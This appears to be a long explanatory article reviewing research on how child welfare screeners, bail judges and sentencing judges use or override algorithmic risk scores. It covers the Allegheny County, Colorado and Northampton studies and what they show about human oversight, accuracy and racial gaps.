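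The researchers could also partly predict the errors from the characteristics of a case, which makes sense if the software was dropping parts of a family's history. Even among reports with the same recalculated score, families whose displayed score was too low were more likely to need services once investigators visited. Staff may have been responding to dangers that neither score captured.

For this reason, the recalculated score can't establish whether a family needed an investigation. It is what the model would have produced with correct inputs, and that prediction can still be wrong. If the recalculated flags were always right, staff would have overridden 43 per cent of wrong flags and about 34 per cent of right ones, a ratio of about 1.3. When so few flags are wrong, the earlier formula requires a ratio of roughly 22, so these overrides would have been harmful overall. But some of the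 overrides that this calculation counts as mistakes were probably sound.

The family whose history the software missed gained the same protection whether the screener corrected the score or ignored it, but the difference matters to an agency that wants its staff to check the tool. Staff who ignore the score lose its help when it is right and have no reason to report its faults. In Allegheny County, decisions on individual cases seem to have limited the damage from the fault, but wrong scores kept appearing until December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have noticed the fault if the display had included the data behind each score, but that this could also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

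### Racial gaps with and without the staff

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared staff's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of screening in for investigation every child with a score of 15 or higher and nobody else. They reported that this policy would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

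In April 2022, days before the researchers were due to present the paper at a conference, county employees told them the data was wrong. The variable that identified each child contained errors, and the county had a better way to exclude families with open cases. The county supplied a new dataset, which reduced the entries for the tool's first two years from 51,750 to 35,697, with one entry for each child in each report.

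In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation within days. The tool alone would have screened in 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using the tool screened in 50.2 and 43.1 per cent respectively, a gap of 7.1 points. Before the tool's launch, the rates were 50.5 and 42.7 per cent, a gap of 7.8 points.

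The correction left the main finding intact but reversed another. In the original analysis the tool alone was more accurate than the staff (51.0 per cent against 46.5), but in the corrected one the staff were slightly more accurate (50.4 per cent against 48.4). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell from their data which is more accurate.

The accuracy measure was doubtful. It counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. An investigation that prevented both outcomes therefore counted as a mistake. Cheng and colleagues also found that staff were not trying to predict these outcomes, and suggested that the tool's targets were the wrong standard for judging staff decisions.

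The correction also weakened the case for comparing staff with a threshold of 15. Cheng and colleagues had chosen that threshold partly because it produced about as many investigations as the staff did. In the corrected data, it would have led to investigations of about 59 per cent of Black and white children combined, while the staff investigated about 47 per cent. Part of the difference in the racial gap between the staff and the threshold could therefore come from the different number of investigations.

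It probably doesn't explain most of it. In the corrected data, 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children had scores high enough for a mandatory flag. Investigating only those children would have meant far fewer investigations than the staff carried out, and the gap would still have been 11.7 percentage points. The 2022 version of the glitch study held the number of investigations constant and also found a wider gap for the tool alone.

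| Analysis | Gap before the tool | Gap for staff using the tool | Gap for the tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, original data | 11.3 points | 9 points | 20 points |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 7.8 points | 7.1 points | 17.9 points |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2022 version | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |

The last row compares reports that include at least one Black child with all other reports, so its figures are not exactly equivalent to those in the other rows. The same analysis found a similar pattern for poverty. With the tool alone, the screen-in rate would have been 65 per cent for children in poorer neighbourhoods and 54 per cent for others, but when staff made the decisions, the rates were 58 and 57 per cent.

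A narrower racial gap does not show that the staff overrode the scores that were wrong. If they had followed the threshold of 15 for a random half of the children and investigated 35 per cent of the rest, chosen at random, they would have screened in 51.5 per cent of Black children and 42.5 per cent of white children. That gap of 9 points is close to the real one, even though the staff would not have considered whether any score was wrong. Racial gaps can also reflect real differences in need, in which case closing them could leave some children without protection.

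Other evidence suggests that the staff's decisions were better than random selection. Investigators often found that families the tool had scored too low needed services, and staff could explain why they disagreed with particular scores. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account of the research, describes a worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If the tool gives weight to old records, and Black parents are more likely to have them, discounting those records would unintentionally narrow the racial gap.

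The county, by contrast, claims that the tool itself has narrowed the racial gap. In its 2024 review, Allegheny County DHS relies mainly on a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. They compared the change in the gap among reports that the tool scored with the change among reports that it did not affect. They estimated that the tool reduced the gap in screen-in rates for the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. For children whose reports staff had screened in, they estimated that it reduced the gap in removals from home from 4.3 to 1.2 points. Across all the reports that the tool scored, they estimated that the screen-in gap fell by 46 per cent. In a second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, researchers at Stanford University, estimated that fall at 32 per cent.

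This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after one because it allows for changes that affected the whole agency. For example, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the county opened 20 per cent fewer cases from the reports that the tool covers, but also saw a similar relative fall among abuse reports that the law requires it to investigate. The method still depends on the assumption that, without the tool, the racial gap would have changed in the same way in both sets of reports. An independent replication would be useful because Vaithianathan led the team that developed the tool and Putnam-Hornstein was a member of it.

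The county's claim is compatible with the finding that staff narrowed the tool's gap, because a score can make staff treat similar families more consistently and still produce a wide gap if nobody can override it. The studies disagree, however, about how much the screen-in gap changed after the launch. Stapleton and colleagues' figures imply a fall of less than a tenth, and the 2022 version of the glitch study found no real change. Both analyses end in 2018 or earlier, while the county's chart of screen-in rates uses 2019 and 2020 scores from a later version of the tool. The difference could come from the later version, the new default decisions or the choice of method.

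### How screeners judged the score

Statistics on overrides leave out the reasons for them. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline over two visits, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two of the supervisors make 14 decisions. These observations show how staff reasoned but are too few to show how often each kind of reasoning led to the right answer.

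Staff usually formed an explanation of what was happening in the family and then asked whether the score fitted it. Workers had a specific reason to doubt the score in the cases of the jailed father and the visiting relative, which came from this research, and in two others. In one, a parent had a criminal record but had stayed out of trouble for ten years and seemed to have started a new life, so the screener disregarded the record. In the other, an example from a supervisor, a teenager had a high score but had been reported only for missing school.

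Screeners also relied on theories about the tool, which were less dependable. The county had told staff little about the model because it feared that they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. So screeners investigated it themselves by guessing scores before running the tool, sometimes as a game, and by running it with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

Staff worked out that repeated reports and younger children generally raised the score. Many also believed that the score rose with the number of people in a report. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lowered it. A screener who dismisses a high score because "it's just a big family" could therefore be discounting a score that would have been even higher with fewer children. One supervisor watched a score change from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the inputs.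 Experiences like this led some staff to see the tool as unreliable, but did not help them identify which scores were wrong.

Their use of the score also depended on how sure they already were. All four supervisors and some of the screeners said that it helped when they were undecided, and one screener followed it more when in a hurry. They generally disregarded scores in the middle of the range because they couldn't tell what to do with them. This could help explain the mixed results of the glitch study, since a wrong score would have been more likely to mislead staff who were undecided or short of time than staff who already had a clear view of the family.

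At least one worker tried to influence the score before it appeared. This worker believed that the type of allegation mattered and avoided entering too many allegations if they might raise the score unfairly. This would not show up in override statistics, because the worker can accept the resulting score. The practice also leaves an incomplete record for the next person who handles the family's case.

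### Pressure to agree

Some screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they had agreed with a score against their own judgement. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode high-risk recommendations. Nobody interviewed knew of an official limit, but some felt they had crossed an unspoken one in certain months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure most high-risk reports led to an investigation.

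The approval rule added to this pressure. A supervisor who wanted to override a high-risk recommendation had to write an explanation. The designers intended this to make people stop and think, and to collect feedback on possible errors. Supervisors found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When replies came, they tended to explain why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one worker said. Some gave up sending feedback.

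Making overrides harder could be reasonable if the tool were much more accurate than the county's screeners, who before the launch had closed one in four of the highest-risk reports without an investigation. The monthly count of overrides couldn't show whether the rule was preventing mistakes, but the written explanations might have helped if someone had compared them with what later happened to the families.

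People may also misjudge how much the score affects them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendations. During an observation, the same screener changed a recommendation from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was too low to trigger the mandatory rule, so the change was not required. An agency that relied only on interviews would have concluded that the score did not influence this screener.

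Investigators also put pressure on supervisors by complaining about visits that seemed pointless. Because investigators never see the score, supervisors struggled to explain why they had ordered the visits. The researchers watched one supervisor screen out a report with a score of 13, partly to spare investigators more work. That override may have been right, but the investigators' workload was not evidence that the score was wrong.

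Override rates in the county depend on how researchers count them. In the 2020 glitch study, staff screened out 34 per cent of reports that displayed a mandatory flag. Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 21 per cent of children, using their original data. They relied on recalculated scores, so some of those children never had a flag on the screen, and staff could close their cases without a supervisor's override.

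The fieldwork took place in 2021, more than three years after the county fixed the fault. By then, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, so they lacked the experience that De-Arteaga and colleagues thought might have protected families from wrong scores. Staff also told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. They had grown used to it, and they no longer expected their objections to change it.

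## Two randomised trials of risk scores in Colorado

Allegheny County gave its score to every screener at once, so researchers had to judge the effect by comparing different years or different kinds of report. Two Colorado counties ran randomised trials instead. In Douglas County, in the Denver area, the agency chose at random which screening teams could see a score, and in a larger county, software chose at random which families had a score. Both counties' tools were built by Rhema Vaithianathan, who had led the development of Allegheny's tool, and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand.

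Teams in both counties opened the score but seldom seemed to follow it. Even so, children in the larger county appear to have suffered less harm when teams had the score. A manager who looked only at how often teams agreed with the score would have suspected disuse in both counties.

### Deciding before seeing the score

Douglas County's teams look up a family's history, go through the new report and discuss it until they reach a provisional decision. Teams with access to the score then open it and consider it before making a final decision. The county filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced the tool. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports, some of which went to teams with a score. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed the discussions and analysed how staff talked about the scores. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, including three on the family's history, four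 and a half on the new report and just under three on the initial discussion.

When a score matched the provisional decision, staff noted the match and went on to the next family. One caseworker said a low score "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a matching score. Mistakes can therefore go unnoticed when the team and the score are both wrong about a family. A team that has underestimated a danger becomes more confident when it sees a score of 3, even though the score does not take the new allegation into account.

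Staff found scores in the middle of the range frustrating. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another thought such scores useless. Although a 12 sits near the middle of the dial, it meant a chance of removal from home far below 50 per cent. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal within two years, and even those with a score of 20 had only a 35 per cent chance. The screen showed the chance of removal at each score, but the teams never discussed it.

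Staff paid the most attention to scores that contradicted the team's judgment, and they nearly always explained them away. They blamed the tool's emphasis on history, its lack of context, and its sensitivity to particular risks such as alcohol. Some of these explanations were specific and plausible. In one case, the team thought that old allegations against a biological parent had inflated the score, although the child was now staying with a different parent and a new step-parent. In another, staff screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.

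Other explanations were wrong. Staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas County model did not use criminal records. The three hours of training had not covered the technical details, and some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials.

The teams also raised their doubts only about scores they disagreed with. If the tool gives too much weight to history, it does so for every family, including those where the team agrees with the score. Staff who raise this objection only when they disagree can catch errors that conflict with their own view, but they will miss any error they share with the tool.

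Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which the team changed its decision after seeing a score, both times from screening the report out to taking further action. The first report alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial details, and nobody could rule out that a child's cuts came from scratching. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker who was "on the fence" urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously. The second report alleged sexual abuse, and the team had screened it out because the child already had an open report. After the team saw a score of 20, a caseworker no longer felt comfortable with the decision, and the team asked the staff handling the open report to combine the two.

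The staff were not resisting the tool on principle. They consulted it when the procedure required, made a game of guessing its scores, and did not treat it as a threat to their authority. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that the tool was new, or that caseworkers tend to have short careers and a weaker position than judges, some of whom have resisted such tools. The staff also knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have made them more diligent about opening the score. A questionnaire might have found very little algorithm aversion in this office, even though the scores changed almost nothing.

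### What the Douglas County figures can show

Eiermann and colleagues also found that higher scores did not go with more decisions to investigate. The coefficient was −0.02 per point of score, with a p-value of 0.72, which means that a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance 72 per cent of the time if none existed.

The sample was small, so this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.04 on the coefficient. For a family with a score of 15 compared with one with a score of 5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 63 per cent lower odds of an investigation to 79 per cent higher odds.

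The coefficient also doesn't measure the score's influence. A team that never saw a score but cared about family history would still investigate high-scoring families more often, because the score is based mostly on history. Allegheny's screeners did this before they had a tool. If the true relationship in Douglas County was close to zero, the teams were probably deciding mainly on the new allegation. The transcripts, in which only two decisions changed, are better evidence that scores had little influence. That count slightly understates the influence, since teams without access had no score to respond to.

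Measuring the score's influence directly requires comparing teams with and without access to it. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who also worked on the transcript study, did this in the main trial, published in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They think staff may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly. The two changed decisions in the transcripts fit this pattern.

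The main trial was also meant to test whether the tool affected repeat reports and foster care placements, according to an abstract in *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), an American Economic Association conference programme. Grimon and Mills say that disruption from COVID-19 and the method of randomisation left the trial without the statistical power to detect such effects. The trial randomised which teams had the score on a given day, so a family reported twice could meet a team with the score in March and one without it in June. Any lasting benefit of the tool would then have spread across both groups.

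So it remains unknown whether the Douglas County teams were guilty of disuse.

### A trial that followed children into hospital

The larger county's trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Grimon and Mills randomised households instead of teams, and a child who was reported again stayed in the same group. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they usually did. For families in the control group, they opened it as usual and found no score. The February 2026 version of the study covers 4,681 children and about 170 workers.

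Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. This gave them a measure of harm that did not depend on what the agency decided to investigate, which avoided much of the problem of missing outcomes. They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to medical appointments.

Children whose teams could see a score had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 3.4 fewer per 100 children. The p-value was 0.068, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Grimon and Mills also built a single index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit, including visits for injuries, emergency visits and visits that doctors had recorded as maltreatment. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Children in foster care scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on the index than other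 children, so the average effect was about a tenth of that gap.

Three checks support the idea that the score caused the difference. Visits for cancer, which child protection should not affect, did not change measurably. The team tried and failed to open the score for about 11 per cent of the children in the group with access, and these children did no better than the control group. Children in the control group fared no worse on days when more of the other families had scores, so the teams don't seem to have helped one group by neglecting the other.

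The teams achieved this without investigating more families. Nor did they investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores.

### The same number of overrides, but better ones

If the number of investigations stayed the same and high scorers were no more likely to get one, something else must explain the improvement. Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation among the children whom the teams screened out. Nobody investigated these children, so investigations can't explain any difference between the two groups in what happened to them afterwards. Random assignment also means the two groups of families faced similar dangers to begin with. If screened-out children came to less harm in the group with scores, the teams in that group must have been better at screening out the children who were safe.

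The results are consistent with this. Harm among screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, although the estimate is imprecise. Among screened-in children, investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent when the team had the score and 6 per cent when it didn't. Investigators did not routinely see the score, so they had no obvious reason to look harder for injuries in one group.

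The change was largest among children whom the teams screened out despite the top score of 20. These children's later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when teams had no access to the score, and about 0.1 above it when they did (p = 0.070). Teams with access still declined to investigate some children with the highest score, but they chose different ones.

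Counting overrides would not have revealed this improvement. In signal detection terms, the teams' criterion seems to have stayed the same while their sensitivity rose.

### How a score can help without being followed

Grimon and Mills think that the score worked by changing what the teams paid attention to. Suppose a family has 14 past reports spread over nine years, and a neighbour now says that the mother's former partner has moved back in. Without a score, the team has to work out how serious the history is from a long list of records. If the team sees a score of 17, it already knows that the history is serious and can ask what has changed since the last report. It still has to decide whether to investigate, but it can give more thought to the partner's return.

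They set this out in a simple model. A child's true risk is r, and the team gets an impression of it, m, which includes some random error. The team's best estimate of the risk lies between the average risk of all reported children, α, and its own impression:

estimate = (1 − γ)α + γm

The weight γ is the variance of true risk divided by the sum of the variances of true risk and the error. The noisier the team's impression, the more the team should rely on the average.

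Suppose the average risk is 10 on some scale and a family seems to the team to be a 20. If the error varies as much as true risk does, γ is one half and the team's estimate is 15. If a summary of the history halves the variance of the error, γ rises to two thirds, the estimate rises to 16.7, and the average squared error of the team's estimates falls by a third. The estimates improve because the team reads the family more accurately. The team does not average its opinion with the algorithm's score, which does not appear in the formula.

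The model shows what would follow if the score made impressions less noisy. To see whether it did, Grimon and Mills examined the notes that teams typed during their meetings. Using the topics in these notes, a statistical model could predict slightly better than chance whether a team had seen a score. Teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody more often (63 per cent of cases compared with 59, p = 0.059). They also used words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", more often (69 per cent compared with 65, p = 0.039).

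The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases. For about half of the children, the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark. Access to the score reduced harm by about 0.1 standard deviations in this half and had no visible effect in the other. The benefits were similarly concentrated in reports that took at least 15 minutes to discuss and in children with a recent hospital visit that might suggest maltreatment. This fits the idea that the score relieved the team of some work, since easy cases require little work.

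The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence that children came to less harm. Grimon and Mills chose the groups of words themselves, and the words about time cover both the past and the present. Teams that used them more often may have been comparing the two, or just talking more about history. Grimon and Mills also note that teams usually spend little of a discussion on family history, so the score can't have freed much time. Discussions were about a minute shorter with the score, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

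Seeing any score, whatever its value, may also have helped by reminding staff to consider the family's history. Grimon and Mills can't rule this out, but they doubt it is the whole explanation, partly because the changes in the notes varied with the score. This matters for human oversight because, if any score would have helped, a wrong one would have helped too, and better outcomes would not show that staff can spot wrong scores.

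Even if the attention account is right, it describes a benefit of using the tool and doesn't show that teams would catch its errors. Nobody in the trial gave teams deliberately wrong scores to see whether they noticed. If the software had dropped part of a family's history, as Allegheny's did, a low score could have drawn the team's attention away from the change that mattered most.

### Could the algorithm have done better alone?

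If the score predicts harm and staff don't follow it, an agency may wonder whether it would do better to remove the staff. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened, using the children in the control group:

1. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30 per cent, to match the teams' own rate.
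2. For children whom both the teams and the algorithm would investigate, and those whom neither would, they used the outcomes in the hospital records.
3. For children whom the teams investigated but the algorithm would not, they assumed that leaving out the investigation would have done no damage. This favours the algorithm.
4. For children whom the teams screened out but the algorithm would investigate, nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped. They tried a range of values for the benefit, R, and subtracted it from the harm each child actually suffered, y. Harm could not fall below H, the level for a child with none of the relevant hospital visits. The result is the larger of y − R and H.
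5. They averaged the outcomes and compared them with those of teams that had the score.

To illustrate, suppose the teams investigate 30 of 100 children and the algorithm would also choose 30, but only 15 children are in both groups. Following the algorithm would mean investigating 15 new children and no longer investigating 15 others, who are assumed to come to no harm as a result. If ten of the 15 new children had no relevant hospital visits, their measured harm cannot fall. If an investigation would reduce harm to the other five by 0.5 standard deviations each, average harm across all 100 would fall by 0.025 standard deviations, half the reduction the real teams achieved with the score. The algorithm would match the teams only if harm to each of the five fell by a full standard deviation, twice the gap between children in foster care and other children.

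In the estimates, teams with the score did somewhat better than the algorithm's best case when the assumed benefit of an investigation was below one standard deviation, and about equally well at higher values. The difference was never statistically significant in the range that Grimon and Mills consider realistic.

Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. Their comparison of harm supports the weaker claim that the algorithm showed no clear advantage even under assumptions that favoured it. Those assumptions also guarantee that the algorithm's best case is at least as good as the teams' record without the score, so the calculation is not evidence that the algorithm beats unaided social workers.

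A more realistic policy would keep the staff but require an investigation above some threshold, much as Allegheny did with its approval rule. Such a rule might have helped teams without the score, since the children with a score of 20 whom they screened out later suffered a lot of harm. Teams with the score had already found most of those children. Requiring them to investigate the remainder would have taken up investigators' time on families whose children were, on average, at little more risk than the rest. One possible reason is that staff considered how much an investigation would help as well as how high the risk was.

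### Differences between groups of children

Grimon and Mills also report that the score narrowed gaps between groups, but most of these estimates are imprecise. Only 170 of the 4,681 children were recorded as Black, and race was missing for 29 per cent. The estimated gap in hospital harm between Black children and others fell by 62 per cent, but chance could easily have produced this result (p = 0.55). The estimated reductions in the gaps for Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families ranged from 55 to 82 per cent, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.17.

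Among children with below-median risk scores, teams without access to the score investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than others. In the trial's most striking result, access to the score reduced that gap by about 40 points, a statistically significant change. But if about half of the Black children had low scores, each trial group would have included only around 40 low-scoring Black children. The reduction was smaller and no longer significant when Grimon and Mills added hospital records of race, or when they used the full range of scores, as they had planned before the trial. The result is too fragile to justify a policy, but it is a good reason to run a larger trial in a county with more Black families.

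The comparison with an algorithm acting alone is firmer for gaps between groups than for harm, because it doesn't require guessing the benefit of an investigation. Grimon and Mills only had to identify the children with scores in the top 30 per cent. The algorithm would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the unaided teams did. Teams with the score had smaller gaps than the algorithm by race, ethnicity, gender and income, though some of these differences were again imprecise. As in Allegheny County, smaller gaps don't by themselves show that staff overrode the wrong scores.

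### How much weight the trials can bear

The two studies' findings are most similar on what staff did with the score. Their designs differ enough that the contrast in results may be weak evidence of differences between the counties.

| | Douglas County | Larger county |
|---|---|---|
| What chance decided | Which teams could see a score | Which households had a score |
| If someone reported the family again | Access could change | Access stayed the same |
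| When the team saw the score | After a provisional decision | After hearing the allegation, before deliberating |
| Evidence on the discussion | Verbatim transcripts | Typed notes |
| Effect on investigations | Slightly more for high-risk reports | No more for high scores, but better-chosen |
| Effect on harm to children | Trial too small to tell | Harm index down 0.05 standard deviations |

Grimon and Mills found the tool's benefit in hospital records. If they had studied only discussions and screening decisions, they would have found teams that consulted a score but investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, and they would probably have concluded that the tool made no difference. Many readers of the Douglas County transcripts might conclude the same about that county's tool. It could have had a similar benefit that the transcripts don't show, or it could have had no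 benefit.

The larger trial also has weaknesses. Grimon and Mills listed their hospital measures in advance but did not specify how they would combine them, and the result with a p-value below 0.05 is for the combined index. Most of the other ways they tried of combining the measures gave similar results, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.10. The effect was smaller and not significant when they counted only whether a child had any visit of each kind, not how many.

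That exception suggests that the benefit was concentrated among a few children who went to hospital repeatedly. Grimon and Mills estimate that access to the score prevented about two thirds of the most extreme cases, those in the top 1 per cent of the index. The top 1 per cent of this sample is about 47 children. They may well be the children an agency most wants to protect, but the result could have changed noticeably if a few of them had had different outcomes.

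The estimates have also changed over time. Grimon and Mills presented preliminary results halfway through the trial in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making*. Their abstract in the American Economic Association programme for January 2024 gave a 32 per cent reduction in injury hospitalisations, compared with 21 per cent now. It also reported that teams with the score investigated high-risk children less often and low-risk children more often. Grimon and Mills later traced this strange result to 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings where staff didn't use the tool, and removed them from the sample. The correction makes sense, and the estimates still show a reduction in injuries, but the exact percentage deserves little confidence.

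The randomisation also had errors. The partner running the software accidentally overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. An attempted repair moved another 80 from the control group to the group with access. It also gave large groups of siblings without a recorded mother a higher chance of having a score, which Grimon and Mills adjusted for. Under an assumption deliberately unfavourable to the tool, the effect on the harm index shrank from 0.050 to 0.041 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.10.

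The developers were closely involved in the research. Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and the random assignments, and the trial is part of a wider research programme she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, another of Allegheny's developers. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a similar tool in another large US county, so Vaithianathan is helping to produce much of the evidence about tools she built. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, and the hospital data came from the state's hospital association, so the developers could not have influenced those records. Their involvement is still a good reason for people with no stake in the tool to replicate the trial.

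In a newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a score alongside the usual records for 4,752 child referrals. When supervisors saw the score, the agency provided more services and foster care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Both trials found signs that children were safer, although decisions moved towards the score in Northampton County and not in the larger Colorado county. How closely decisions follow a score is therefore a poor guide to its value.

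Timing may explain part of the contrast between the two Colorado counties. Teams in Douglas County saw the score after they had already reached a decision and most of the discussion was over, so they could treat it as confirmation or explain it away. Teams in the larger county heard the allegation, saw the score and then deliberated, so the score could still affect which questions people asked.

The Douglas County order helps oversight because it preserves the team's independent judgement and leaves a record of what the team thought before it saw the score. Researchers need that record to measure appropriate reliance. However, staff may benefit less from the tool when it is right. Neither trial tested this, since each county used only one order and the counties differed in many other ways. An agency could test it by randomly varying when its teams see the score and then following the children's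 hospital records.

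## Other public services, and why workplace results differ from laboratory results

In child protection, staff who departed from a risk score seem to have done families little harm and some good. Professional discretion looks worse in the courts, where judges often override risk scores. In a study of 62 judges, most would have done better to follow the score.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

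In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, bail judges decide which defendants to release before trial. By law, they must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. Each judge reads a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, and facts that the algorithm does not use, such as a full description of the charges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 of the judges' cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

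A judge may override the algorithm because she accepts its risk ranking but wants to release more people, or because she thinks the ranking is wrong. Only the second reason involves her ability to spot errors. To measure that ability separately, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those released go on to miss court or face a new arrest. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm.

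Some of those 80 low scorers will have been held in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. To address this, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random, so all the judges face similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show how such people behave when free. The researchers fitted a line across all the judges to extend the estimate to a judge who would release everyone.

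About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and around 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence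 while on release. Years of experience did not predict who did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to be among the better judges.

About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants of equal risk than the algorithm did. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so accuracy and fairness did not conflict here.

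Public scrutiny did not improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a competitive partisan election, judges seeking re-election followed many more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain defendants. They returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

These results are compatible with the bail study in Dane County, where following every recommendation would have led to worse decisions than the judge's own. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, including a threshold that called for cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases constant and tested only the ranking, which can be good even if the algorithm recommends detaining too many defendants.

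The bail judges are also a poor stand-in for social workers. They usually decide from the report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes, and they typically ask the defendant no questions. A social worker who has visited the home has more information to weigh against a score.

### Sentences in Virginia

In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences, to keep the least risky quarter of them out of jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points on a worksheet. If the total fell below a cutoff, the cover page had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A judge could ignore the tick without giving a reason, because the ordinary sentence still complied with the state's guidelines.

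*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed 44 per cent of these recommendations. The tick still influenced judges. Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than very similar defendants just below it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. But judges seem to have offset their leniency towards people with a tick by treating people without one more harshly, so the overall share of defendants going to jail or prison did not fall. Reoffending did not fall either, and the estimates point to a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years.

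Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions that found less jail time for low-risk offenders. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding, because they counted everyone the tool covered.

Many of the overrides concerned age. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times added only nine. Judges often spared defendants under 23 from incarceration despite their high scores, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by only 4.

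Whether this was disuse depends on the purpose of sentencing. Sparing a high-risk 20-year-old is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but sentences also reflect how much blame a person deserves, which the score did not measure. In the 2024 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the judges were probably pursuing aims of their own. They estimate that following the score strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

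The judges' treatment of race is harder to defend, because they were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same high score. Racial gaps did not measurably change statewide, but they widened in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff decisions produced a smaller racial gap than the score alone would have. Because the effect of discretion on racial gaps varies, an agency has to measure that effect in its own decisions.

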